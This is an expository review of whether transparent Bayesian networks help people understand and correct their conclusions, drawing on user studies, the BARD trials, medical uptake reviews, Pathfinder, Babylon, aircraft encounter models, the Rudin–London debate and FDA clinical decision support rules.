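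- The tree method arranges chains of reasoning into a diagram that leads to the conclusion.
- The scenario method groups the evidence into stories and shows how strongly the evidence supports each one.
- The table method lists the important evidence, then the variables through which it affects the conclusion, then the effect on each of those variables.
- The language method describes the most probable explanation in sentences built from templates.

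The plain network and the scenario method tied as the easiest to understand, with 11 votes each. By this measure, the other three explanation methods were harder to follow than the network they were supposed to explain. The table method got 11 votes as the most confusing, and the language method got eight. Eleven participants thought the plain network gave the most insight, compared with four for the scenario method and three for the language method.

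The researchers also sorted the participants' written and spoken answers by whether the person had reached a conclusion and whether they had doubts about it. With the scenario method, 12 people reached a conclusion without doubts. With the table method, 13 could not reach a conclusion.

Many complaints were about notation. Participants asked what the percentages meant (nine times), what the arrows meant or how the diagrams had come about (seven times), and what the colours meant (six times). Five found the label "infinite" in the tree diagram confusing. A short legend might fix some of this, so the votes may partly reflect how well each method was presented. The researchers had to work out some of the presentation themselves, and they found the table method especially hard to judge because its published description did not state what readers needed to know beforehand.

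Butz and colleagues acknowledge that their example may also have favoured the scenario method, because the homicide network came from the paper that introduced the method. The more serious limitation is that they recorded whether people felt able to reach a conclusion but did not check whether it was right. The scenario method might have been persuasive without being informative, because a coherent story about a murder can sound convincing even when the evidence for it is weak.

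### Tracing evidence along paths

A newer method tries to show the route by which each piece of evidence affects a conclusion. Sevilla, Babakov and colleagues (2024), in *Explaining Bayesian Networks in Natural Language using Factor Arguments*, call such a route a factor argument. In their running example, a small teaching network about lung disease, a patient has an abnormal X-ray but no tuberculosis. The X-ray makes it more likely that the patient has either tuberculosis or lung cancer, and since the patient does not have tuberculosis, lung cancer becomes more likely.

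The program produces such an explanation in four steps:

1. It finds the paths from each piece of evidence to the variable in question.
2. It works along each path and estimates, from the probability tables, how much each step changes the odds of the next variable.
3. It checks whether the paths work independently. If their combined effect is close to the product of their separate effects, it presents them separately. Otherwise it merges them into one argument.
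4. It ranks the arguments by how much they change the odds of the conclusion and puts the strongest into words.

The third step matters because treating arguments as separate can give the wrong answer. Suppose a safe opens only when two keys have turned, and each key turns half the time, independently of the other. The safe is open with probability 0.25, so the odds are 1 to 3. Learning that the first key has turned multiplies the odds by 3, which gives a probability of 0.5. The same is true of the second key. If both keys have turned, a reader who treated them as two separate arguments would multiply by 3 twice and get 0.75, although the safe is certainly open. The program therefore presents the two keys together.

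In the fourth step, the program fills in sentence templates. It writes "causes" when the reasoning follows an arrow and "is evidence that" when it goes against one. It also describes the size of each change with a word. An increase in the logarithm of the odds is "certainly" if it is more than 10, "strongly" if more than 1, "moderately" if more than 0.5 and "weakly" if more than 0.1. These words are easy to read but imprecise. With natural logarithms, "strongly" could describe a rise from 1% to 3% or from 1% to 99%.

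The arguments are also approximations. Sevilla and colleagues tested them on seven networks with 5 to 37 variables, using 200 random questions for each. They multiplied the arguments' effects together and compared the resulting probabilities with those from a standard inference algorithm, which is itself approximate. The average error ranged from 0.07 to 0.14. Rank correlations were at least 0.92, so the method usually got the order right, but it tended to exaggerate the strength of the evidence. An explanation of a transparent model can therefore be inaccurate, a problem more often associated with explanations of neural networks. The program becomes slow on large networks, and they recommend it for networks with around 20 variables.

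To find out whether the explanations helped, the researchers recruited 25 people from their own professional contacts in computer science and engineering. Only two were experienced users of Bayesian networks, and seven had never heard of them. The researchers dropped four participants who had misunderstood the task or rushed through it.

Each participant saw two cases from the lung disease network, with three explanations for each. The baseline explanation stated how the probability had changed, for example that the chance of the patient not having bronchitis had risen from 55.0% to 80.7%. The incremental explanation listed the evidence for and against the change. The third used factor arguments. All three came with pictures of the network. Participants rated each explanation from 1 to 5 and then chose the one that had helped them most.

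| Explanation | Easy to follow | Helped me understand | Chosen as most helpful |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 3.63 | 3.24 | 9 times |
| Incremental | 2.93 | 3.15 | 5 times |
| Factor arguments | 3.83 | 4.10 | 27 times |

Factor arguments did better than both alternatives on understanding, by statistically significant margins, but they were not significantly easier to follow than the baseline. Some participants found them too detailed, while others valued the detail.

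These ratings also measure perceived understanding, since none of the questions had a right answer. The participants did not know which method the researchers had developed, which removes one source of bias. But the significance test for the final choice treats the 41 votes as independent, although they came from 21 people, most of whom voted twice, so it somewhat overstates the evidence.

The incremental explanation is the first stage of a later version of the table method from the homicide survey, so this approach did badly with two groups of people. But its developers intended it for clinicians and had demonstrated it to some, and neither survey shows how clinicians would rate it. The trial of factor arguments does not show how clinicians would rate those either, because its participants were computing specialists and engineers, although its cases were medical.

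The trial also left out the version of factor arguments that seems most relevant to the errors in Rehder's experiments. When one cause affects the probability of another, the program can write a contrastive explanation, which first states what the evidence would usually suggest and then explains how the other cause changes this. The researchers used only the direct version, which describes each step without the comparison.

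### Solving problems with network software

Tests whose questions have correct answers provide better evidence. The best of these come from research on BARD, a program that guides people with little training through building and querying a Bayesian network. The research agency of the US intelligence services funded BARD's development, hoping to help analysts reason more accurately and write better reports.

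*Widening Access to Bayesian Problem Solving* (Cruz, Connor Desai and colleagues, 2020) tested BARD with people working individually. In London, 59 people were given three difficult problems about uncertain evidence. One group of 29 had BARD and up to three and a half hours to learn it. The other 30 had blank Word documents and up to an hour and a half for general advice on reasoning with probabilities. Each person had two and a half hours per problem, and the best performers in each group received a bonus. Independent markers then scored the written reports.

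The BARD group earned 48% of the available marks and the control group 32%. On the questions that explicitly asked for probabilities, the scores were 48% and 20%. Glass's delta, the difference between the group averages divided by the control group's standard deviation, was 0.85 for the full reports and 1.62 for the explicit questions. Psychologists usually call anything above 0.8 large.

*Individuals vs. BARD* (Korb, Nyberg and colleagues, 2020) tested the full system, in which a team discusses and combines its members' work. The researchers randomly assigned 198 people to BARD teams and 58 to work alone with Google's office software. The people working alone learned pen-and-paper methods that could solve every problem exactly. Participants worked on the problems over five weeks.

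| Problem | Individuals, share of marks | BARD teams, share of marks | Glass's delta |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smoking and cancer | 27% | 57% | 1.6 |
| Kernel error, part 1 | 23% | 47% | 2.2 for both parts |
| Kernel error, part 2 | 18% | 62% | |
| Cyberattack, part 1 | 10% | 23% | 1.4 for both parts |
| Cyberattack, part 2 | 19% | 34% | |

The teams had their largest lead on the second part of the kernel error problem, which required explaining away. Software can help with this because it does the calculation that people tend to get wrong. The second part of the cyberattack problem tested another common difficulty, deciding how much weight to give two pieces of evidence that may share the same source of error. The teams did better there too, but they still lost about two thirds of the marks.

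The effect sizes do not show how much of the improvement came from the Bayesian network, because teams have an advantage even without special software. A typical team had about five active members. If five people each write a report and can tell which one is best, that report will on average be almost 1.2 standard deviations above the individual average, assuming report quality follows a bell curve. Real teams will not always recognise their best report, but 1.2 is a large share of an effect between 1.4 and 2.2. Korb and colleagues did not test any teams without BARD. They consider it highly unlikely that such teams would have done as well, and the London experiment gives some support for this because it found a large effect for people working alone.

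They also suggest that teamwork added to the benefit of the software, since the average effect for teams (1.7) was twice the effect for individuals in London. The effect was larger because the control group in the team experiment did much worse, earning 17% of the marks overall compared with 32% in London. Teams who used BARD earned 41%, less than the 48% earned by Londoners who used it alone. The two experiments shared only two of their three problems and recruited and paid people differently, so neither comparison is strong evidence about teamwork.

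About half of the participants dropped out during the five weeks. The dropout rate during training was higher in the BARD condition (29%) than in the control condition (12%), perhaps because BARD training took longer. People who found the software difficult may have been the first to leave, which would make it look easier to use than it is. Korb and colleagues reply that analysts would choose whether to use BARD, so those who disliked it would not use it anyway. That argument holds only when use is voluntary, so it would not apply to a hospital that required its staff to use such a tool.

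The problems also suited the software, because BARD's developers wrote or chose them and stated all the necessary probabilities in the text. An analyst or doctor usually has to estimate these, and a correct calculation from poor estimates still gives a poor answer. BARD's reports had a recognisable format, so the markers could not be fully blind to who had used it. To check for bias, the researchers disguised some reports as coming from the other group, which made no detectable difference to the marks.

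BARD's developers compare it to a calculator, and the comparison is also a fair guide to what the experiments show about understanding, because someone can get the right product from a calculator without being able to multiply. Participants had to choose variables, draw arrows and enter probabilities, so they must have understood something about how a network represents a problem. But Korb and colleagues scored only the reports, not the networks behind them, and Cruz and colleagues did not test whether people could still explain away correctly after they stopped using the software.

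All the BARD participants built their networks or helped build them. A doctor who receives a finished network from another hospital has not chosen its variables or thought about its arrows, and may find it much harder to understand.

### Whether readers would notice a mistake

A common argument for transparent models is that people can find errors in them. In *Explanation in Human-AI Systems*, a review for the US military's research agency, Mueller, Hoffman and colleagues (2019) recommend relevant tests, such as asking participants to predict what a system will conclude or to look for faults in it. None of the experiments described here gave people a finished network with a deliberate mistake and asked them to find the mistake.

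Such a test would be easy to design. Suppose someone types 0.1 instead of 0.01 in the no-fault, no-leak row of the pump network's alarm table, which lowers the probability of a pump fault after an alarm from 0.505 to 0.359. An engineer who sees only the 0.359 has no obvious reason to object, but one who inspects the table can compare the 0.1 with the plant's records. Researchers could measure how many engineers make that comparison, how long they take, and how the results change when the network has 50 tables instead of one.

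They could also count false alarms, where an engineer rejects a correct answer. The psychology experiments suggest that these would be common. Someone who explains away too little expects the probability of a fault to stay fairly high after a leak is found, so the correct drop to 0.109 may look like an error. If that person changes the table until the output seems plausible, the network will become less accurate.

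Calculation revealed the mistakes in the loan and liver cancer networks. Transparency made this easier, because the networks' probabilities were available to query, but looking at the graph would not have been enough in either case.

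## Records of use in medicine and aviation

The published record suggests that hospitals rarely decide to install Bayesian networks. Experiments don't test that decision, because researchers give participants a network and ask them to use it.

### How many networks reached the clinic

Kyrimi, McLachlan and colleagues (2021), in *A comprehensive scoping review of Bayesian networks in healthcare*, searched for papers whose abstracts mentioned Bayesian networks or probabilistic graphical models along with the word "medical" or "clinical". They found 3,810 papers and kept 123 that described a Bayesian network for supporting medical decisions or predictions. All 123 were published between 2012 and 2018. They excluded naive Bayes classifiers and papers that compared several machine learning methods. Two reviewers read each paper.

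None of the 123 papers gave any sign that its network was in clinical use.

| What the paper contained | Papers (of 123) |
|---|---|
| A clear account of the clinical benefit | 101 |
| An accepted test of accuracy | 94 |
| A graph that made medical sense to the reviewers | 42 |
| A user interface | 12 |
| Evidence of accuracy on patients from another period or place | 6 |
| A small study of whether the network could change decisions | 3 |
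| A trial of its effect in practice | 0 |

This does not prove that hospitals use no Bayesian networks. A paper that introduces a new network cannot report whether a hospital later adopted it. Even if the papers were a random sample and always reported use, finding none among 123 would be compatible with a true rate of about 2%. *Bayesian Networks in Healthcare* (McLachlan, Dube and colleagues, 2020), a study of the same papers, points out that commercial products may also never appear in journals. The search took place in early 2019, so it does not cover more recent networks. The trauma network discussed earlier did reach a small prospective evaluation, but its figures measure accuracy, not whether patients received better care.

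### Why transparency may not have helped

Most of these networks were not transparent to anyone outside the team that built them, so they are weak evidence that doctors do not care about transparency. Only 65 of the papers printed the complete graph, 34 described the variables in detail, and seven gave all the probabilities. A doctor at another hospital could not have fully inspected or rebuilt the 116 networks whose probabilities were not all published.

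Missing evidence is another likely cause of the low uptake. Of the 123 networks, 117 had not been tested on patients from another period or place, so a hospital that required such a test would have rejected them however easy they were to understand. According to McLachlan and colleagues, other kinds of decision support systems have also spread slowly, so the low uptake may have little to do with Bayesian networks in particular.

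Kyrimi, Dube and colleagues (2021), in *Bayesian networks in healthcare*, looked for explanations in 116 of the same papers, which described 111 different systems. They sorted the barriers that authors mentioned into six groups:

- inadequate data
- clinicians' resistance to new technology
- models that lack clinical credibility
- no demonstrated effect on care
- poor predictive accuracy
- no evidence that the model works elsewhere

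Some of these barriers concern how well a network fits a hospital's systems and routines. Hospitals store records to different standards, and much of the information is in free text that a network cannot use directly. Most networks also require measurements such as blood pressure to be divided into categories, which loses information. Clinicians may resist a tool that interrupts their work or challenges their autonomy, and health officials tend to be more familiar with regression than with Bayesian networks.

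Authors named benefits such as handling missing data, updating a prediction as results arrive, answering questions about any variable, and saving money. Some also said that Bayesian networks are easy to understand, and suggested that this could help overcome clinicians' resistance.

These are mostly the opinions of people who build networks. Kyrimi and colleagues did not interview doctors who had turned one down. They found that authors rarely mentioned barriers and seldom connected them with solutions, and they consider this lack of thought a very likely reason for the poor uptake. But they did not test whether uptake was higher for networks whose authors had discussed barriers.

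To measure the effect of transparency itself, researchers would need to offer similar hospitals a transparent model and an opaque one with the same accuracy, interface and supporting evidence. None of the records described here includes such a comparison. They can still show whether people managed to build a large network, whether anyone used it, and how it went wrong.

### Pathfinder

Pathfinder showed early on that people could build a large Bayesian network by hand. It helped pathologists identify lymph node diseases from tissue slices under a microscope. The pathologist entered features such as the presence of dead cells, and the program listed the possible diseases with their probabilities and recommended further features to look for.

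*Probabilistic Similarity Networks* (Heckerman, 1991) describes two versions of Pathfinder, both based on the knowledge of one expert, the pathologist Bharat Nathwani. Pathfinder III was a naive Bayes classifier. Pathfinder IV added links between features. Heckerman and Nathwani first tried to draw its graph directly and failed, then succeeded with two techniques that broke the work into smaller judgements.

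The first technique was the similarity network. The expert linked pairs of diseases that he found easy to compare. For each pair, he drew a small network containing only the features that help tell the two diseases apart. Software then merged the small networks into one large graph.

The second technique, the partition, reduced the number of probabilities he had to estimate. For each feature, he grouped the diseases that the feature does not help tell apart, and gave one set of probabilities per group. For one tissue feature, he needed only five groups to cover all 63 diseases. For dead cells, he grouped diseases by how aggressively they progress, because the body has time to clear the cells away when a disease progresses slowly.

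| | Pathfinder III | Pathfinder IV |
|---|---|---|
| Diseases | 60 | 63 |
| Features | 112 | 108 |
| Probabilities in the model | 16,620 | 74,854 |
| Probabilities the expert had to give | 16,620 | 13,736 |
| Hours to build, before testing | 43 to 48 | 82 |

Some of the probabilities were zero, a case that the theory behind the merging did not cover, so the expert also had to confirm that he agreed with the independences that the merged graph implied. This took more than eight hours, and he called it "quite painful". The program usually updated its probabilities in less than a second, but for some features in the largest cluster of linked variables it took almost 20 minutes.

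Each number had a meaning, which helped the builders correct mistakes. When the expert disliked a diagnosis during testing, the builders could usually find the cause easily. For example, he had said that a certain kind of cell cluster never occurs in most of the diseases. While evaluating Pathfinder III, he saw such clusters in diseases where he had ruled them out, so he watched for them in his daily work for a year and gave better probabilities for Pathfinder IV.

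Other mistakes went unnoticed when the expert revised his probabilities. If he gave a feature zero probability for some disease, he left blank the rows that depended on that feature, and he had to fill them in if he later raised the probability. Despite their care, he and Heckerman sometimes forgot, and one of the resulting inconsistencies made Pathfinder IV do worse than its predecessor on a test case.

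### How Pathfinder's diagnoses scored

Heckerman tested Pathfinder III and Pathfinder IV on 53 cases that other pathologists had referred to Nathwani. A community pathologist entered the features she saw. The expert then rated each version's probabilities from 0 to 10, without knowing which version had produced them. The ratings averaged 7.99 for Pathfinder III and 8.94 for Pathfinder IV, a statistically significant difference.

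To test whether the improvement mattered to patients, Heckerman asked the expert for his own probabilities, based on the same list of features. Heckerman then worked out which diagnosis would be best for the patient under each set of probabilities, given the harm each possible misdiagnosis would do. Pathfinder III's best diagnosis matched the expert's in 47 cases and Pathfinder IV's in 50.

He measured the harm from the mismatches in micromorts, or one-in-a-million chances of death. The average loss per case was 340 micromorts for Pathfinder III and 16 for Pathfinder IV. At the $20 per micromort that the expert considered reasonable, Pathfinder IV was worth about $6,000 more per case. But only six cases contributed to Pathfinder III's average, because a matching diagnosis counted as no loss, and the difference between the models was not statistically significant at the 5% level.

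The person who supplied Pathfinder's probabilities also set the standard and rated the results, so the test shows how well the network reproduced his judgement, not how it compares with independent experts. Heckerman did not use the patients' true diseases as the standard because, in a separate study that did, a non-specialist's mistakes in recognising features hid the difference between the versions. A pathologist who misreads the slide will get a poor answer from either version, however clear its tables are. When the book appeared, the team was still planning to compare pathologists who had access to Pathfinder with those who did not.

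Pathfinder led to commercial products. Heckerman (2023), in *Heckerthoughts*, recalls that he, Nathwani and Eric Horvitz started a company, Intellipath, to build similar systems for all types of tissue. A second company, Knowledge Industries, covered diagnosis in other fields, and Microsoft later hired its founders. He says both companies produced successful systems for several years, but gives no figures for how many people used them or how patients fared. McLachlan and colleagues note that recent patents for Pathfinder do not mention Bayesian networks, which may mean later versions dropped them.

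### Babylon and counterfactual diagnosis

Babylon, a British company that offered medical consultations through an app, used a much newer diagnostic network. Its researchers Richens, Lee and Johri argued in *Improving the accuracy of medical diagnosis with causal machine learning* (2020) that diagnostic programs are wrong to rank diseases by posterior probability, as they usually do. This is the probability of each disease given the patient's symptoms and history. A disease can be very probable but unrelated to the symptoms, and a doctor wants to know what is causing them.

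In an invented example, half of all patients have a common condition that causes a symptom in 1% of those who have it. A rare disease affects 2% of patients and causes the symptom in 80% of those affected. Other causes produce the symptom in 2% of all patients, and all the causes act independently.

| | Common condition | Rare disease |
|---|---|---|
| Probability before the symptom is known | 0.50 | 0.02 |
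| Probability given the symptom | 0.56 | 0.40 |
| Probability that curing it would remove the symptom | 0.12 | 0.39 |

The posterior ranking puts the common condition first, although the symptom has barely changed its probability. The counterfactual ranking in the last row is based on what would have happened to this patient without the disease. A cure removes the symptom only if nothing else is causing it. The rare disease is the only cause of the symptom in 0.02 × 0.8 × 0.995 × 0.98 = 0.0156 of all patients. Since 0.0405 of all patients have the symptom, the probability that curing the rare disease would remove this patient's symptom is 0.0156 / 0.0405 = 0.39.

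When a patient has several symptoms, the method adds these probabilities to get the expected number of symptoms that a cure would remove, which Richens and colleagues call expected disablement. A second measure, expected sufficiency, is the expected number of symptoms that would remain if every other possible cause were absent.

Counterfactual ranking requires stronger assumptions than posterior ranking. The arrows must represent causes, and even correct probability tables are not enough. Suppose a symptom occurs in half of the people with a disease and half of those without it. The disease may have no effect, or it may cause the symptom in half the population and prevent it in the other half. The probability table is the same in both cases, but curing the disease would never remove a sick patient's symptom in the first case and always would in the second. Babylon's network avoided this ambiguity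 by assuming that diseases can cause symptoms but never prevent them, and that each disease acts independently. A doctor who reads the tables must also know this assumption to understand the ranking.

The researchers compared both rankings with 44 doctors on 1,671 written cases. Each doctor listed the diseases that might explain a case, and the program produced a list of the same length. An answer was correct if the list included the true disease. The doctors averaged 71.4% accuracy, the posterior ranking 72.5% and the counterfactual ranking 77.3%. The program placed in the top 25% of the doctors with the counterfactual ranking and in the top 48% with the posterior ranking. Both rankings used the same network, so the gain of almost five percentage points came from the change in how the program ranked diseases.

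Doctors wrote the cases for the test, so each had a tidy description and a known answer. Real patients forget symptoms, describe them vaguely and may have a disease that the network does not include. The study does not show whether patients who used the app got better care.

Babylon listed its shares in New York in 2021 and collapsed in 2023, when eMed bought its British business. The collapse is weak evidence about the network, because Babylon's finances depended on much more than diagnostic accuracy. The company also employed doctors and accepted fixed payments to look after patients in the United States.

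Outsiders could not inspect Babylon's Bayesian network. Kyrimi and colleagues had only limited marketing material suggesting that the company used Bayesian networks at all, including one it reportedly claimed was the largest in the world. The company's engineers could look up any probability in the network, but patients and outside doctors had to rely on published test results, much as they would with a neural network.

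### Simulating aircraft encounters

An early use in aviation was a diagnostic system for jet-engine repair, which engineers built using partitions, according to Edward Shortliffe's foreword to Heckerman's book. MIT Lincoln Laboratory, a research centre that works for the US government, has since built Bayesian networks that generate simulated flights.

Collision-avoidance systems warn pilots of nearby aircraft and tell them to climb or descend. Real flights can't provide enough tests of these systems, because dangerous encounters are too rare and too risky to stage. Engineers therefore simulate very large numbers of encounters with and without the system, and compare how often the aircraft collide or nearly collide. The results are only meaningful if the simulated aircraft fly like real ones.

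Kochenderfer, Edwards and colleagues (2010) describe the laboratory's approach in *Airspace Encounter Models for Estimating Collision Risk*. They used a dynamic Bayesian network, which repeats the same variables at each time step and has arrows from one step to the next:

p(x₀, …, x_T) = p(x₀) × p(x₁ | x₀) × … × p(x_T | x_{T−1})

Here x stands for a group of variables such as altitude, airspeed, acceleration, turn rate and vertical speed. One network describes the initial state, and another gives the probabilities of the next turn rate, vertical speed and acceleration. The researchers divided the measurements into categories and filled in the networks' probability tables by counting cases in a large collection of radar tracks. To simulate a flight, a program draws an initial state from the first network and then each change from the second.

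An engineer can check the table for vertical speed in such a model against the radar tracks. The table gives the probability that an aircraft climbing at low altitude will keep climbing. A pilot can judge whether it makes sense to leave out an arrow, such as one from airspeed to turn rate. The engineer can also generate thousands of flights from the model and look for impossible ones. Lincoln Laboratory has published the tables of several of its models, so outsiders can make these checks too.

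Some errors come from the model's structure and would remain with unlimited data. Pilots usually turn towards a chosen heading and then stop, but if the next turn rate depends only on the current state, the model has no record of how long an aircraft has been turning. If an aircraft has a 5% chance of ending its turn in each second, the average turn lasts 20 seconds, but 4.6% of turns last longer than a minute, and a turn that has already lasted a minute is no more likely to end in the next second than one that has just begun.

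The model's assumption that two aircraft move independently could also be wrong. If an air traffic controller sees them converging and tells one to turn, their movements are linked. The laboratory therefore built separate models for encounters in which a controller is likely to intervene and for those in which pilots have to see and avoid each other. Using the wrong model could make a collision-avoidance system look better or worse than it is, even if every table matched the radar data.

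Errors in modelling rare manoeuvres can distort a risk estimate out of proportion to how often those manoeuvres occur. Suppose pilots make a sudden climb in 1% of encounters, and a collision-avoidance system fails in 10% of these but only 0.1% of the others. The overall failure rate is 0.01 × 0.1 + 0.99 × 0.001 = 0.00199. If the model makes sudden climbs half as common as they really are, the estimate falls to about 0.0015, which understates the risk by a quarter. This error adds only 0.002 to the model's log loss for predicting whether an encounter includes a sudden climb. An engineer could find it by comparing the model's probability of a sudden climb with the frequency in radar tracks, if the tracks contain enough sudden climbs to estimate it.

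## When transparency is worth a loss of accuracy

A model's error does harm only if nobody corrects it in time. A hospital may therefore be better off with the less accurate of two models if its doctors catch more of that model's mistakes. A simple rule with a few quantities determines whether they catch enough, and much of the debate about transparent models in medicine and criminal justice is about the size of those quantities.

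### A rule for comparing two models

Let e be the share of cases that a model gets wrong, and c the share of those errors that reviewers notice and put right before they do harm. If all the remaining errors are equally harmful, the total harm is proportional to

e × (1 − c)

A Bayesian network can make more errors than an opaque model and still do less harm if reviewers catch a larger share of them. In a hypothetical example, an opaque model is wrong in 5% of cases and reviewers catch 10% of its errors, so errors remain in 4.5% of cases. A Bayesian network for the same task is wrong in 7% of cases, but reviewers catch 40% of its errors, so errors remain in 4.2%.

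This lead depends on the reviewers. The two models tie when reviewers catch this share of the network's errors:

1 − (0.05 / 0.07) × (1 − 0.10) = 0.357

Below about 36%, the opaque model is the better choice. The required share rises quickly as the network becomes less accurate:

| Network's error rate | Share of its errors that reviewers must catch to tie |
|---|---|
| 5.5% | 18% |
| 6% | 25% |
| 7% | 36% |
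| 8% | 44% |
| 10% | 55% |

The 40% is a guess, because none of the experiments with readers described earlier measured how many errors people catch in a finished network. A hospital could measure the real figure by planting 600 wrong predictions among correct ones and asking doctors to review them all. If the doctors caught 40% of the planted errors, the margin of error would be about four percentage points, just small enough to rule out 36%. The planted errors would have to resemble real ones and be rare enough that doctors did not start looking for them.

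Comparing the final outcomes directly would take much longer. A trial that used each model on a separate group of patients would need about 72,000 patients per group to distinguish 4.2% from 4.5% reliably.

### Wrongful overrides and unequal harms

Reviewers also reject correct answers. If they wrongly override a share w of the model's correct predictions, the harm becomes

e × (1 − c) + (1 − e) × w

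In 10,000 cases, the network makes 9,300 correct predictions and 700 errors, of which 420 remain after review. The opaque model leaves 450 errors. If reviewers override 1% of the network's correct predictions, they add 93 errors, for a total of 513. Assuming nobody wrongly overrides the opaque model, the network loses its advantage once reviewers override one in every 310 of its correct predictions.

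A doctor who can read a network has more chances to object to it, and people's difficulty with explaining away suggests that some of those objections would be wrong. But a doctor who can read the reason for a surprising but correct answer might be persuaded to accept it. Transparency could therefore lead doctors to override correct answers either more often or less often.

Errors also differ in how much harm they do. Suppose a missed disease does 20 times as much harm as a false alarm. Of the opaque model's 500 errors, 100 are missed diseases, and of the network's 700 errors, 150 are. In both rows for the network, reviewers catch 280 errors:

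| Model and review | Missed diseases left | False alarms left | Harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opaque model, 10% of each kind caught | 90 | 360 | 2,160 |
| Network, 40% of each kind caught | 90 | 330 | 2,130 |
| Network, only false alarms caught | 150 | 270 | 3,270 |

The last row may be the most realistic. Doctors look at a patient when the model raises an alarm, but it raises none when it misses a disease. In that case, a transparent model does little to prevent the most harmful errors unless doctors also review the patients it classifies as healthy.

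### Changed conditions and faults found early

Error rates change after a model is released. Suppose the pipes in the pump example age and leaks become three times as common. An engineer can change one number in the network, the probability of a leak, from 0.1 to 0.3. The probability of a pump fault after an alarm then falls from 0.505 to 0.271. A classifier that learned to predict faults directly from the alarm has no number for leaks, so it will keep giving 0.505 until someone collects new records and retrains it.

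In *Bayesian vs Neural Networks*, the computer scientist Reiter makes this argument for medicine, using the example of a model that predicts which Covid patients will need intensive care. When new data arrive on how well a vaccine protects young men against a new variant, a modeller with a well-structured Bayesian network can add them without changing the rest of the network. The modeller can also base one part of the network on a randomised trial, which doctors trust more than patterns in records, and another part on expert judgement.

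Faster repairs can outweigh a small difference in accuracy. Suppose that, in the invented case, conditions change and the error rate after review rises to 9% for both models. Repairing the network takes one month, and repairing the opaque model takes four. Over the year, errors remain in 4.6% of cases with the network and 6.0% with the opaque model, a gap of 1.4 points instead of the original 0.3.

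Reiter offers this as an informed opinion based on discussions with colleagues and does not measure repair times. Replacing one table is safe only if the change in the world affects only that table. A new variant may change both how well the vaccine works and how ill people become, and a modeller who updates only the vaccine's table will then leave an error elsewhere. Reiter also accepts that Bayesian networks are the wrong tool for recognising cats in pictures, where training data are plentiful and conditions hardly change.

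Developers can also find faults before a model goes into use, which lowers e itself. Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, describes a project to predict failures in New York City's electrical grid, using records that went back to the 1890s. On a fixed dataset, the algorithms performed within 1% of each other. Interpreting the results brought larger gains because it exposed errors in the data and false assumptions about how the data had been generated. The team's most accurate models were simple ones with meaningful variables.

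Inspecting the network before release reduces the final harm only if it finds errors that later reviewers would miss, so errors that both would catch should not be counted twice. Suppose the network makes 700 errors and reviewers would catch 280 of them, leaving 420. If inspection removes 200 of those 280, reviewers catch only the other 80, and 420 errors still remain. The inspection may still save the reviewers work.

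### What Rudin and London disagree about

Rudin argues that people should use interpretable models for high-stakes decisions instead of trying to explain opaque ones. She calls it a myth that accuracy and interpretability necessarily conflict. Her main example is COMPAS, a proprietary tool that US courts use to predict whether a person will be arrested again. It needs more than 130 inputs, yet she reports that three rules based only on age and the number of past crimes are just as accurate.

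She also expects opaque models to do worse in use than in tests, because people make mistakes when they fill in long forms. If clerks have a 1% chance of entering each answer wrongly, 73% of forms with 130 answers will contain at least one mistake, compared with 2% of forms with two answers. But this is an argument for short models. An opaque formula with two inputs would have the same advantage, while a large Bayesian network might need as many inputs as COMPAS.

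Other parts of Rudin's argument concern c. COMPAS does not include the seriousness of the current crime, and judges are supposed to take it into account themselves. Rudin suspects many judges do not know this. With a transparent model, they could see that the variable is missing and adjust for it.

Rudin does not think added explanations give reviewers the same help. If an explanation agrees with the opaque model 90% of the time, it is wrong in the other 10%, and the reviewer doesn't know which cases those are. Even an explanation that reproduces the model's predictions can give the wrong reasons. The news organisation ProPublica fitted a simple model to COMPAS scores and concluded that the scores depended on race. Age and criminal history are correlated with race in such data, so a simple model can rely on race to imitate a tool that does not use it. Rudin therefore argues that COMPAS might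 not depend on race, except through the correlation between race and its inputs.

The philosopher Alex John London takes the opposite position for medicine and puts tested accuracy first. Doctors prescribed aspirin for pain for almost a century without knowing how it worked, and still do not fully understand lithium. They rely on these drugs because experience and trials have shown that the drugs help. Doctors have also been misled by plausible explanations. Surgeons long preferred to remove as much breast tissue as possible because a theory of how cancer returns seemed to justify it, until trials showed the theory to be false.

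Reviewers who can see a model's reasoning may not improve its decisions, because they can only compare that reasoning with what they believe about the disease. If those beliefs are often wrong, reviewers will catch few errors and override many correct answers. The accuracy lost by choosing a transparent model harms patients whether or not review helps.

London also worries that readable models encourage misuse. A doctor who sees a plausible link in a graph may assume it is causal and base a treatment on it, even though the researchers tested only the model's predictions. The lung cancer network that almost always recommended surgery shows how this could happen.

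The pneumonia model predicted a lower risk of death for patients with asthma. For supporters of transparency, this shows why doctors must be able to see what a model has learned. London replies that the mistake would be to use the model for a question its data cannot answer, and he proposes approving a system only for specific tasks on which researchers have tested it. But someone must first think of the right test, and in the original project, researchers noticed the asthma pattern because it appeared in a set of readable rules learned from the same records.

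In terms of the rule, the disagreement looks like this:

| Quantity | Rudin | London |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy lost | Usually little, if the variables are meaningful | Can be substantial, and patients bear the cost |
| Errors caught by reviewers | More, because they see what the model uses and omits | Uncertain, because medical theories are often incomplete or false |
| Errors from misuse | Greater with opaque models | Possibly greater with readable ones |
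| Best safeguard | A model that people can inspect | Trials of each intended use |

Rudin and London disagree less about accuracy than it seems. Rudin makes her claim mainly about tables of data and accepts that deep learning has large advantages on images. London's examples of successful opaque systems include one that detects eye disease in photographs of the retina. The evidence in earlier sections fits both positions, since Bayesian networks came close to the best rival in some comparisons on tables and fell far behind on images. London also objects to a blanket preference for simple models, but this objection still allows choosing one where tests show that it does no worse.

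Their disagreement about review is harder to resolve. Some medical ethicists have replied to London that a less accurate but more interpretable system could lead to better health, because patients are affected by what doctors do with a prediction. That is possible whenever e(1 − c) is lower for the interpretable system. To show that it happens, researchers would have to give doctors both kinds of model and compare the doctors' final decisions. The trials of patients' outcomes that London calls for could also test this, if one arm used a transparent model.

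Rudin adds that such comparisons may be rare because companies can charge for each prediction from a secret model, but can hardly charge for three rules that anyone can copy. A shortage of transparent products is therefore weak evidence that they would perform badly.

### What US rules require

In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates medical software that counts as a device. In 2016, Congress excluded some software that supports clinical decisions. FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) explains how the agency interprets this exclusion. The current version dates from 29 January 2026 and replaced one that FDA had issued only three weeks earlier. It is guidance and does not bind anyone, but the criteria themselves are law. Software is exempt only if it meets all four:

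- It does not process medical images or signals, such as an electrocardiogram.
- It displays or analyses medical information about a patient, or other medical information such as clinical guidelines.
- It supports a health professional with recommendations about prevention, diagnosis or treatment.
- It lets the professional independently review the basis for its recommendations, so that he or she does not rely primarily on them.

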